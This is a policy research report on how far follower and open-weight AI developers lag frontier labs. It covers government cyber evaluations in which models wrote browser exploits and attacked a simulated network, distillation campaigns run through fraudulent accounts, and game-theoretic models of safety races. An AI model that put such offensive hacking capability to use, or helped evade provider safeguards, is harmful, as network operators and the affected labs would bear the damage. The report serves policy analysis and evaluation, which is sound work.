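The most recent estimate, from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, places GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch's cyber index. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe this as the distance from "today's" best open-weight model, so the lag is counted back from October. Z.ai had announced GLM-5.3 by mid-August, so part of the lag is probably time that passed after the model appeared. If so, the figure is consistent with AISI's.

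### What Kimi K3 could and couldn't do

Moonshot released Kimi K3 as an online service on July 16, 2026 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. Between those dates, UK AISI and CAISI (2026) released a joint assessment of the model's hacking ability.

One test was ExploitBench, which uses 41 real flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs programs embedded in web pages. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, and must write an exploit, a program that uses the flaw to attack. It earns credit for each milestone, starting with reaching the faulty code and crashing the program. The last milestone is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any commands on the victim's machine.

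Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent, against 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, but all of Kimi K3's credit came from the earlier milestones. It achieved arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 flaws, while the best American models achieved it on an average of 20. The overall score therefore understates how far Kimi K3 trails the leaders in the ability that matters most to an attacker.

The other test was a 32-step attack on a cyber range called The Last Ones, a simulated network of about 20 machines. The attack starts with the attacker already inside the network and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

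| | Average step reached, of 32 | Complete attacks in 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Best American models | 28.5 | 6 and 7 for the top two |
| Kimi K3 | 17 | 1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 11 | Not given |

Kimi K3's one complete attack in ten attempts matters more than its average, because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has a one-in-ten chance of success, 22 attempts give a 90 per cent chance of at least one success. One success is weak evidence for that rate, though, and the test range has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. On a real network, the first failed attempt might alert someone. Kimi K3 did not refuse to attempt the attack, and UK AISI and CAISI conclude that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it has access.

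The two institutes did not convert these results into a lag in months. On Raschka's general index, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out. The reports that it rivalled the leading American models may therefore have been fair for general work, but they were wrong about writing exploits.

Open-weight models soon improved. In October, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It did this for six versions of Firefox, at a cost of about $1,000 each. This was the same kind of task as the Kimi K3 test, but not a repeat of it, because Firefox doesn't use V8.

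### Why the estimates disagree

| Source and date | Follower | Test | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General index | 64 days at release, 93 by December 3 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | Amazon's Ergo | General index | 175 days at release, 177 by December 3 |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best open-weight models since 2023 | General index | 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open-weight models of early 2026 | General index | 4 months on average, or 6 by the stricter rule |
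| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General benchmarks | 6 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General benchmarks | 8 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Open-weight models | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | Short cyber tasks | 4 and 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber range | Just under 7 months |
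| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Cyber benchmarks | 4 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Cyber index | 6–7 months |

A lag can appear on one benchmark and not on another. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking...* (2026) reports that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench it came behind both. Easy tests can also hide a lag. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96 per cent on one of CAISI's mathematics benchmarks, too close to the maximum to show which model is better.

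Followers also tend to do better on public tests than on private ones. By DeepSeek's own figures, DeepSeek V4 Pro was as good as American models only two months older. CAISI, which chose its benchmarks before seeing the results and kept some of them private, found a gap of eight months. In programming, GLM-5.2 was 6 percentage points behind GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of software repairs, and 36 points behind on PortBench, which CAISI wrote and has not published. PortBench may be harder, but developers can also practise on public tests or very similar tasks, and Epoch thinks open-weight developers plausibly do so more aggressively.

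Scores also depend on settings, such as how long a model reasons before it answers. In Epoch's October 2025 data, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an ECI score of 138.0 without extended reasoning and 142.4 with it. That difference equals nearly four months of progress, since the best ECI score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, according to Epoch AI. The wording of instructions has a smaller effect. CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai recommends for mathematics, and GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 per cent lower without it. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, and thinks it slightly underestimated them as a result.

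All these estimates count from the day a leader releases a model, although the leader has usually had it for some time. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, note that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. They suppose that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, 114 days before it released Fable 5. Amazon's Ergo reached Fable 5's level 175 days after that release. If Mythos was already as capable as Fable 5 in February, Amazon was 289 days behind Anthropic, or more than nine months. People outside Anthropic can use the extra months only if the company tells them about the model before releasing it.

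### Catching up with today's best

A lag of 93 days means that Moonshot has matched the best model of 93 days ago. It is not a forecast of when Moonshot will match today's best model, which will take longer if the leaders have just made a large advance.

That seems to have happened in November 2026. Claude Fable 5.1 had scored 166 on the ECI, according to Mantell and Stewart. Its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 174, which Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, say is higher than the earlier trend predicted. If Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Fable 5.1 on the ECI, as it does on Raschka's index, it would be 8 points behind Fable 5.2, and Moonshot would need about seven months to close that gap at 14 points a year. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag at release was therefore two months looking back and about seven looking forward. A legislator who wants to know how long a new safeguard will matter needs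 the forward figure, which for now can only be forecast.

The same problem affects the cyber estimates. AISI recorded some of its largest jumps ever in April 2026, from Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and warned that its findings don't predict whether open-weight models will repeat those jumps. Counting back six to seven months from Barry's October estimate gives mid-March to mid-April, about when the jumps began, so the estimate is too coarse to show whether GLM-5.3 had made the same jump.

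Researchers disagree about whether the gap is closing. Cloutier and colleagues argue that open-weight developers take half as long to catch up in each new era of AI. In their data, open-weight models took 8.5 months to match OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, and 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5, which they treat as the start of the era of AI agents. But there have been only three eras, and the result depends on which model is chosen to represent each. GPT-5.2 scored higher than Opus 4.5 on their tests and took six months to match, well over half the time for o1-preview. They also say that Kimi K3 may outscore Fable 5 on their benchmarks, but that they still prefer Fable for their own work.

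Raschka's figures show no steady trend. The lag at release was 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025, 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Epoch's average lag rose from three months to four. AISI's cyber figures are the best evidence that the gap is narrowing, because the same institute measured both periods, but the old and new ranges overlap.

### Followers at home and abroad

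The followers include both American and Chinese companies, although American debate often treats the follower as a Chinese company with an open-weight model. The strongest open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is Chinese. Amazon's Ergo is American, and on December 3 it was 84 days further behind the leaders than Kimi K3.1 Pro was. A rule that covered only foreign models or only American developers would therefore exclude one of the two.

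Some followers don't publish their weights. Nearly all these studies compare open-weight models with closed ones, so they don't directly measure a company like FollowCo, the exempt American developer in the earlier example, which sells access to a closed model. Epoch's data give some idea of how such a company might compare. Meta released Muse Spark as a closed model in April 2026, and it scored 155.1 on the ECI, about the level that Anthropic and OpenAI had reached two months before. Kimi K2.6, released 12 days later, scored 151.6, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, a closed Chinese model, scored 149.1. The uncertainty on each score is several points, so the order could be different, but on these figures the follower closest to the leaders was American and closed. Meta's revenue is far too high for it to be exempt from the state laws, but a smaller company that did as well might be.

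### On a home computer

Even when a model's weights are public, people may not be able to run it on their own computers. The largest open-weight models need far more memory than a home computer has, so CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on data-centre chips in the cloud. Smaller models reach the same ability later.

In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that the best models able to run on a single gaming card were 6 to 12 months behind the best in the world. The card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, cost under $2,500. For example, EXAONE 4.0 32B, a small model from the South Korean company LG, scored 74 per cent on a set of graduate-level science questions in July 2025. OpenAI's o1 had scored 75 per cent the previous December. Epoch cautions that developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks, so the delay in practical use may be somewhat longer.

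That measurement is now more than a year old, and models can do much longer tasks than they could then. At a conference run by AI Engineer (2026), one speaker predicted that a graphics card with 32 gigabytes of memory, as much as the RTX 5090 has, would run a model as good as GLM-5.2 within about 18 months, an estimate he called conservative. Since GLM-5.2 was already six months behind the leaders, home computers would be able to run a model as good as a leader's about two years after the leader released it.

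A criminal doesn't have to wait until a model can run on a home computer, because renting machines is cheap. AISI estimated that one long attempt at its cyber range cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, at the developers' advertised prices, compared with about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. That delay matters mainly if governments start requiring companies that rent out chips to monitor how customers use them.

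### Figures a policymaker could defend

Three to eight months is a defensible range for the time between a leader's release and an open-weight model of similar general capability. Six months is a reasonable single estimate, since it is Epoch's average under its stricter rule and CAISI's result for GLM-5.2, and it is close to Ergo's lag. Figures of two or three months come from public benchmarks, where followers appear closest to the leaders.

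Followers are an estimated four to seven months behind the leaders in cyber capability, and which end of that range to use depends on the decision. An official setting a deadline for hospitals to repair their software should assume four months, because attackers may have the capability by then. An official weighing the cost of delaying a leader's release should also assume four, because the leader's advantage may be that short and the delay could use it up. Seven months or more is a reasonable estimate for an unusually large advance such as Mythos Preview, but nobody has yet shown that followers take longer to match such advances.

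There is no comparable figure for biological weapons. CAISI tested whether GLM-5.2 would answer sensitive biology questions, but not whether its answers were correct, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other dangers from its cyber results.

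## How do followers catch up, and would they slow down if the leaders did?

Followers advance partly through their own work and partly by learning from the leaders. If the leaders slowed a little, followers would have less to learn from them and would probably slow down too, but if the leaders slowed a lot, followers would overtake them. How much the leaders could slow before being overtaken depends on how fast followers could advance without leaders to learn from, which nobody has measured.

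### Cheaper chips and better algorithms

The cost of training a model to a given standard falls every year, even for a developer that copies nobody. For example, training a program to recognise objects in a standard set of photographs with 93 per cent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023). Chips improved, doubling the computation a dollar bought about every two years. Algorithms improved faster, halving the computation needed for that accuracy every nine months.

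In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Amodei guessed that the cost of a given ability in language models was falling about fourfold a year. At that rate, matching a model that cost LeadCo $100 million would cost FollowCo $25 million a year later and about $6 million the year after.

Pilz and colleagues describe this with two functions. A developer spends i dollars, which buy an amount of computation f_h(i). The algorithms turn that computation into performance:

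p = f_a(f_h(i)).

Both functions improve over time, which has two effects. Reaching a given performance p takes less money, so more developers can do it (the access effect). A given budget i also buys more performance, so a developer that keeps spending the same amount gets a better model (the performance effect). Tucker and colleagues had earlier described the same two effects for training data in *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020).

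Falling costs therefore spread old capabilities without removing the leaders' advantage. In Pilz and colleagues' illustration, a large investor reaches some dangerous capability first, a mid-sized company reaches it later, and eventually an individual can afford it. By then the large investor has developed stronger capabilities. Amodei says leading companies spend the savings from better algorithms on training smarter models.

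The performance effect matters less where ability has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so the best-funded developer has almost nothing left to gain, and everyone else catches up. Some dangerous uses may have a practical ceiling too. Once a model can break into most poorly defended networks, a better one adds little for an extortionist who attacks only those networks. For such harms, the leaders' further progress helps only if defenders use it, and the date when the capability becomes cheap matters most.

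### Does scale stop paying?

*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* challenges the idea that the best-funded developers stay ahead. Its argument from diminishing returns rests on a formula for loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. With C as the training computation,

loss = 1070 × C^−0.155 + 1.7.

No amount of computation removes the 1.7. The paper compares two developers that both start with $1,000. One spends $1,000 on each new model for ever, while the other multiplies its budget by about 3.6 a year. Both benefit from cheaper chips (1.4-fold a year) and better algorithms (2.8-fold), so the small developer's effective computation grows about 3.9-fold a year and the large one's 14-fold. After t years the difference in loss is

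1070 × [(3.9^t × C)^−0.155 − (14^t × C)^−0.155],

where C is now the computation that $1,000 bought at the start. The difference grows at first and then shrinks, as both developers run into the same floor. It peaks at

t = ln(ln 14 / ln 3.9) / (0.155 × ln 3.6) ≈ 3.3 years,

and by the tenth year it is less than half its peak. An older estimate of the exponent, 0.057, puts the peak about ten years after the start.

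The leaders' advantage in measured ability has not shrunk so far. On Epoch AI's index, the average gap between open-weight and closed models was about 7 points in October 2025 and about 8 in the first five months of 2026. The leaders have also shown no signs of diminishing returns. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score on the index rose almost twice as fast after April 2024 as in the two years before.

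Epoch links that acceleration to reasoning models and reinforcement learning, which the formula leaves out. The formula describes a model learning to predict a fixed body of human text, whereas a model that practises tasks by trial and error can go beyond what people have written. *Meek Models* concedes that its conclusions may not hold for such training, and that a tiny difference in loss can hide a large difference in ability. For example, few words in ordinary text depend on arithmetic, so a model that cannot add may predict text almost as well as one that can.

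The assumption that everyone benefits equally from better algorithms is also doubtful, since OpenAI published the design and data of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. However, the leaders' spending may be growing more slowly than the paper supposes, which would shrink their advantage. Mantell and Stewart report that capital spending by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since GPT-4's release in March 2023, a growth rate of roughly 1.5-fold a year, though that total covers far more than training.

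None of this refutes the long-run claim, because Moonshot and Amazon aren't small developers and their budgets are growing too. A fairer test would follow developers on a fixed small budget, but the paper calls its own data on this inconclusive. The gap looks constant or growing when the paper sorts models by size, but closes quickly when it sorts them by the price of running them, which fits the finding that a gaming card could run models only 6 to 12 months behind the best. For models with 7 billion parameters, the paper expects the gap in training to peak around 2027, so its main prediction can't be tested yet, and a legislator writing rules for the next three years can't rely on it either way.

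### Published research, staff and proof that it can be done

Followers also learn from what the leaders discover. Pilz and colleagues thought that as the leaders published less, better methods began to spread mainly through employees changing companies. But staff also move from followers to leaders, which pay more. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for China's lower cost of living.

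Sometimes a follower only needs to know that something is possible. Epoch calls this the "four minute mile" effect, because once one runner had broken four minutes, others soon did too. When Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, outsiders knew only the outline of its design. Within seven months, a small academic team had built a rival, RoseTTAFold, which scored 80 per cent on a measure of accuracy, compared with 90 for AlphaFold 2. Epoch roughly estimates that RoseTTAFold took about half the computation. OpenAI's o1 had a similar effect in 2024. Several laboratories released reasoning models within months, some of them trained with several times less computation.

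According to Amodei, copying was unusually cheap in that case because reinforcement learning for reasoning was new, so even OpenAI had spent little on it and the first million dollars bought large gains. Any company with a strong ordinary model could add this training stage at low cost, as DeepSeek did with R1. Amodei expected such cheap copying to end once the leaders were spending hundreds of millions of dollars on the same stage. Cloutier and colleagues describe a recurring cycle in which a leader jumps ahead with a new method and the others reverse-engineer it until the next jump.

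Epoch doubts that borrowed ideas can make up for having about a tenth of the leaders' computation, as many followers do. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computation as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Even if a follower understood a new method on the day of its release, it would still need perhaps three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep advancing in that time. MiniMax and Z.ai also use more computation for experiments than for their final training runs, which suggests that they still have to work out much for themselves. The leaders also read the followers' papers, so they gain some of the benefit of shared ideas too.

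### The dispute over distillation

Leading developers complain about distillation more than any other way followers catch up. Distillation works better when the leading model's outputs include its intermediate reasoning, which leading developers now usually hide.

According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax obtained more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within a day. Anthropic concludes that these companies' rapid advances "depend in significant part on capabilities extracted from American models". According to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American think tank SCSP, Anthropic later accused operators linked to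 Alibaba of obtaining another 28.8 million exchanges between April and June 2026.

OpenAI has made accusations similar to Anthropic's. In February, it told Congress in a memo that DeepSeek was making "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American laboratories (Taipei Times, 2026). In September, it accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026). Both companies compete with the developers they accuse, and Anthropic uses the accusation to argue for tighter chip controls. The counts indicate how hard followers tried to copy Claude, but don't measure how much the copying improved their models.

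Nathan Lambert, a researcher who helped build the open model Olmo 3, tried to estimate that benefit in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. DeepSeek's share of the exchanges, about 150,000, was too small to matter. Moonshot and MiniMax together had over 16 million, or about 150 to 400 billion tokens at 10,000 to 25,000 tokens each. Lambert's team had used about 20 billion tokens for a comparable stage of training Olmo 3, so the two companies' exchanges were enough to improve a model noticeably.

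Lambert still didn't consider distillation a crucial factor, because in reinforcement learning a model has to attempt the tasks itself. Generating those attempts takes most of the computation, and another model's answers can't replace them. Lambert's later post, *How distillation is used today*, describes copied answers as a way to start a model off in an unfamiliar field, before a long process of further training. Distillation accounts for less of the result as that further training grows, and the strongest model is often not the best one to distill from.

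Epoch takes a position between the two sides. It examined smaller models that DeepSeek made by distillation, which means training them on R1's outputs. A model with 32 billion parameters scored 94 per cent on a set of mathematics problems, compared with R1's 97, but 62 per cent on graduate-level science, compared with R1's 72. A model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 84 per cent in mathematics and 34 in science. A narrow skill therefore passes to a small model more easily than broad knowledge does. From this and a few similar cases, which it describes as patchy evidence, Epoch guesses that distillation lets a follower get close to a leader's general ability with several times less computation, but probably not ten times less.

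Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Fable 5. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests this would explain why Kimi K3 did well on general benchmarks but badly at writing exploits. Anthropic blocks advanced hacking requests, so a model trained on Claude's public answers would get few examples of that skill. If so, safeguards on a leader's model also slow the spread of the blocked capability to followers.

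This explanation is weak. Anthropic released Fable 5 about five weeks before Kimi K3 appeared, which Lambert thinks was too late for it to have affected K3, though Moonshot could have used older Claude models. GLM-5.2 also shows the opposite pattern. CAISI found it closer to the leaders in cyber ability than in general ability. Moonshot may simply have spent less on training its model to write exploits.

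A delay at Z.ai after copying became harder offers better evidence. The company had planned to release its next flagship, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed the date. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) quotes a person familiar with the matter who blamed the delay partly on American companies' improving defences against distillation. That is one anonymous source, but the defences could hardly have delayed a flagship model if distillation contributed almost nothing. Interconnected's *Why Do Some Chinese AI Labs Distill* predicts that losing distillation will be a temporary setback that hurts independent laboratories more than large technology companies with plentiful data of their own. The delay at Z.ai, an independent laboratory, is so far consistent with that prediction.

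Distillation probably saves followers some months and a good deal of money, especially in fields new to them, but it doesn't explain most of their ability. Chan, a witness at a congressional hearing in April 2026, took the same view, citing research that American scientists recognise as original.

### A simple model of catching up

A small model can show how these channels work together. It is an illustration, not a forecast. Suppose a leader gains g points a year on some index of capability. A follower gains a points a year from its own research and computation, plus k points for every point by which it trails, because a larger gap leaves more to copy:

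follower's speed = a + k × gap.

The gap changes by g − a − k × gap each year, so it settles where that is zero, at

gap = (g − a) / k.

If g = 12, a = 6 and k = 1, the gap settles at 6 points, which is six months of the leader's progress. The follower then advances at 12 points a year too, half from its own work and half from copying. Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, calls the actual situation an equilibrium of "perpetual catch-up", and this example is a simple version of it.

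| Leader's speed | Gap settles at | Follower's eventual speed |
|---|---|---|
| 12 points a year | 6 points (6 months) | 12 points a year |
| 9 points a year | 3 points (4 months) | 9 points a year |
| 5 points a year | No gap: the follower overtakes | 6 points a year |

Leaders set the pace only while they move faster than followers could by themselves. Suppose a follower can manage a speed of 6 alone. If the leader slows to 9, the follower also slows to 9, because it has less to copy. If the leader slows to 5, the follower passes it and continues at 6.

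The adjustment takes time. Two years after slowing from 12 to 9, the leader is 6 points below where it would otherwise have been, while the follower is only 3.4 points below, a little over half as much. The drop to 5 is also slow to take effect. The follower needs almost two years to draw level, so a leader that paused briefly would lose some of its lead but not all of it.

This is hard to apply to real companies. The best score on Epoch's index has been rising by about 14 points a year, and open-weight models trail by about 8 points. Very different kinds of followers would produce that same gap but react very differently if the leaders halved their pace to 7 points a year.

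| Follower's own speed (a) | Copying rate (k) | Result if the leaders slow from 14 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.75 | Gap settles at 4 points; follower slows to 7 |
| 6 | 1 | Gap settles at 1 point; follower slows to 7 |
| 10 | 0.5 | Follower overtakes after about 20 months and continues at 10 |

We therefore can't tell from the measured lag whether followers would slow down. It also isn't safe to assume that a and k are constant. If they were, the gap should have widened when the leaders sped up in 2024. Instead, by the approximate figures in SCSP's report, the gap between the best American and Chinese models fell from 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to 9 by that November. Chinese companies may have been improving faster on their own, and reasoning was a new method that they could copy cheaply. SCSP warns that we can't tell from the narrowing which of these was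 responsible.

### How fast could followers go alone?

A shortage of computing power is the best reason to think that *a* is low for Chinese followers. They need computing power for experiments as well as final training, so a shortage also means fewer discoveries. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites an estimate that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, will produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Chinese developers have made up some of the difference with smuggled chips and rented foreign data centres. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reports that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to stretch from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. This suggests that Moonshot's speed depends heavily on computing power it may lose.

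However, followers have found ways to use less computing power. Amodei, who wants strict chip controls, credits DeepSeek with "genuine and impressive innovations" in its V3 model. DeepSeek improved how a model stores what it has already read, and went further than others with a design in which only part of the model works on each token. Even so, Amodei judged that V3 was close to American models 7 to 10 months older, and that it cost about what the usual yearly decline in costs would predict. More recently, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters, and says a new design lets it match models with two to three trillion.

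Followers also learn from one another, and would keep doing so if the American leaders stopped. In *Two Loops*, Luong (2026) counts over 100,000 models derived from Alibaba's open-weight Qwen family, and describes a loop in which wide use leads to improvements, which lead to wider use.

Epoch nevertheless expects the companies with the most computation to innovate faster. Google developed the transformer, the basic design of today's language models, and OpenAI developed reasoning models. Some discoveries also save more computation in larger training runs, so the richest developers gain most from them. On this evidence, Chinese followers would still advance on their own, but much more slowly than the leaders. Anthropic thinks the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if it cut off both illicit chips and distillation. That estimate assumes that followers would advance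 quite slowly on their own, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in the conclusion.

American followers may be faster, because chip controls don't apply to them. Amazon and Meta can buy as many chips as the leaders if they spend the money. A well-funded laboratory with little revenue, which the state laws largely exempt, can do the same. For a leader-only rule, the relevant *a* is that of the fastest developer the rule doesn't cover. If that developer is an American company with billions to invest, its *a* might be close to the leaders' speed, and even a small slowdown by the leaders could let it overtake them.

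The growing use of AI in AI research complicates the estimate further. Leaders can run more copies of better models to speed up their work, which raises g. But followers also use the leaders' public models as research assistants, according to Anthropic, and they increasingly have capable models of their own. As the followers' models improve, a should rise even if the leaders stop publishing or selling anything.

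It also matters how the leaders slow down, because a rule that delays releases could lengthen their lead, while a limit on development would shorten it. If LeadCo kept training at full speed but released its models later, followers would go some months without new models to learn from while LeadCo's private lead grew. In the model, k falls and g stays the same. If LeadCo stopped training but kept selling its best model, followers could go on copying it until they caught up.

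If the fastest exempt developer could reach at most two-thirds of the leaders' present speed on its own, slowing the leaders by a quarter would keep them in front, but with a smaller gap. Halving their speed would keep them in front only if that developer's own speed was below half of the leaders' present speed, and the evidence is too thin to say whether it is. Both estimates assume that followers don't try harder when they see a chance to take the lead.

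## Does competition from exempt developers make regulated firms less careful?

Competition from exempt developers gives a regulated firm a reason to cut any precaution that the law leaves to its judgement. The pressure should be strongest when an exempt rival is close behind, and weaker when customers insist on the precaution or the firm would suffer from a disaster. Most of the support for this comes from mathematical models, and little comes from how AI companies have behaved.

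The law still sets a minimum. If it requires LeadCo, the regulated leader in the earlier example, to test its models for hacking ability, LeadCo must run the test no matter how close FollowCo gets to catching up. But LeadCo might drop other tests it used to run voluntarily. It might also weaken its safety framework, because the American state laws let each company write its own.

### Trading safety for speed

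*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between *n* teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival wins safely. The "enmity" *e* measures how much a team minds losing. At *e* = 1, losing to a safe winner is as bad as a disaster.

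Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the best team leads the second by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level *s*, the second team can win only by going just below *s* − Δ, so winning is worth about *s* − Δ to it. Staying behind is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The second team has no reason to overtake as long as the first amount is no larger than the second, so the leader can safely go up to

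*s* = Δ / *e*,

or to full safety if Δ is larger than *e*. With *e* = 1, a leader ahead by 0.6 runs a 40 per cent risk of disaster, and a leader ahead by 0.3 runs a 70 per cent risk. FollowCo can therefore make LeadCo less careful just by being close.

Their formulas give the following risks of disaster when *e* = 1 and µ = 2, meaning capability can affect the score twice as much as precautions can.

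| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

In the model, adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, because the top two are likely to be closer in capability. The exception is when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than precautions. Knowing rivals' capabilities also adds to the danger, since a team that knows a rival is close has a reason to cut corners. This seems to count against disclosure rules, but the teams in the model choose how careful to be only once and can't react to what the others do.

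### How much safety a lead can pay for

In a simple example, LeadCo has a capability of 10 and FollowCo has 8, and precautions lower a company's capability. If FollowCo takes no precautions, a rule that lowers LeadCo's capability by 1.5 points leaves LeadCo ahead, 8.5 to 8, but a rule that lowers it by 2.5 points puts LeadCo behind, 7.5 to 8. A rule on LeadCo alone must therefore lower its capability by less than two points to keep it first. If the 2.5-point rule applied to both companies, LeadCo would stay ahead, 7.5 to 5.5.

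Voluntary precautions change this calculation. If FollowCo voluntarily puts a point into safety, LeadCo can put in up to three without falling behind. If instead only LeadCo was already putting in a point voluntarily, a new rule requiring another 1.5 would bring it down to 7.5, behind FollowCo. LeadCo could get back in front, while still obeying the law, by becoming less careful and dropping its voluntary precautions. The rule would then add only half a point of safety instead of 1.5.

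The example leaves out several factors. A court might make FollowCo pay for the damage its model does, which would give it a reason to take precautions even without a regulator. LeadCo might have far more computing power and use it to rebuild its lead. FollowCo's 8 also depends partly on LeadCo, because followers copy leaders and may slow down when the leaders do. Second place may also be quite profitable. The review *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) notes that existing models largely assume a winner-takes-all race, and that users' expectations and regulatory scrutiny can also influence developers.

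Some customers would count LeadCo's precautions as an advantage. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) modelled one AI provider that supplies several competing businesses, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. An agency loses money when its chatbot gives bad legal advice. Competition generally led the agencies to invest more in safety than would have maximised the industry's profits. The provider sometimes invested too little, because the agencies kept part of the benefit. Legal minimum standards raised safety investment, although strict ones cut profits and could drive the provider out of the market.

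Tsoy's model covers everyday errors but not catastrophes. The difference matters because companies have less incentive to prevent harms that are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). A travel agency, for example, will pay for a chatbot that doesn't embarrass it but has much less reason to pay for filters that stop extortionists from using AI to attack a hospital.

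### When a rule helps and when it backfires

Han, Pereira and colleagues (2019), in *To regulate or not*, asked when an AI race needs regulating at all. In their model, unsafe teams work *s* times as fast as safe ones (*s* is now a speed) but lose everything with probability *p*. In a short race for a large prize, two safe teams each expect half the prize. Two unsafe teams also expect half each, but they finish sooner and may lose it, so their rate of return is *s*(1 − *p*) times as high. Both teams are better off being safe if

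*p* > 1 − 1/*s*.

But an unsafe team can also take the whole prize from a safe one. When teams copy whichever strategy has done well, safety spreads only if

*p* > 1 − 1/(3*s*).

If cutting corners makes a team 1.5 times as fast, these limits are 33 and 78 per cent. Han and colleagues call the range between them the dilemma zone. In this zone everyone would gain from safety but the teams race anyway, so a rule helps. Above 78 per cent the teams are careful without a rule, and below 33 per cent a rule does more harm than good, because the setback is rare and speed is valuable. The dilemma zone grows with more teams, since one unsafe team is enough to beat all the safe ones. However, the regulator in this model is equally likely to catch any unsafe team, so the results show when a rule helps but not what happens if it exempts some teams.

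*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) proves that when two companies build a product in turn, a weak rule on the wrong one can reduce safety. A general-purpose developer adds some safety to a model, then a specialist adapts the model and may add more. In the simplest version of this setup, each company's cost is the square of the amount of safety it adds, and the two share revenue equal to the final safety level.

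With an even split, each company adds 0.25 and the product reaches 0.50. If a regulator requires only the specialist to deliver at least 0.38, the developer can stop spending on safety, because the specialist must reach 0.38 anyway. The specialist does no more than required, so safety falls from 0.50 to 0.38, while the developer's profit rises slightly, from 0.1875 to 0.19. If the regulator instead requires 0.5 from the developer and 1 from the finished product, safety is twice what it was without a rule, and each company earns more than it did then, at 0.25. Neither company would have spent that much unless it knew the other had to.

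This result doesn't show that leader-only rules backfire, because it concerns partners in one product, and LeadCo and FollowCo are rivals. The backfiring also comes from regulating only the specialist, while the American state laws put their duties on the developer. The effect may also depend on the details of the model. Tsoy, who represented costs differently and included competition between the downstream companies, did not find it.

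### When the rule leaves out a competitor

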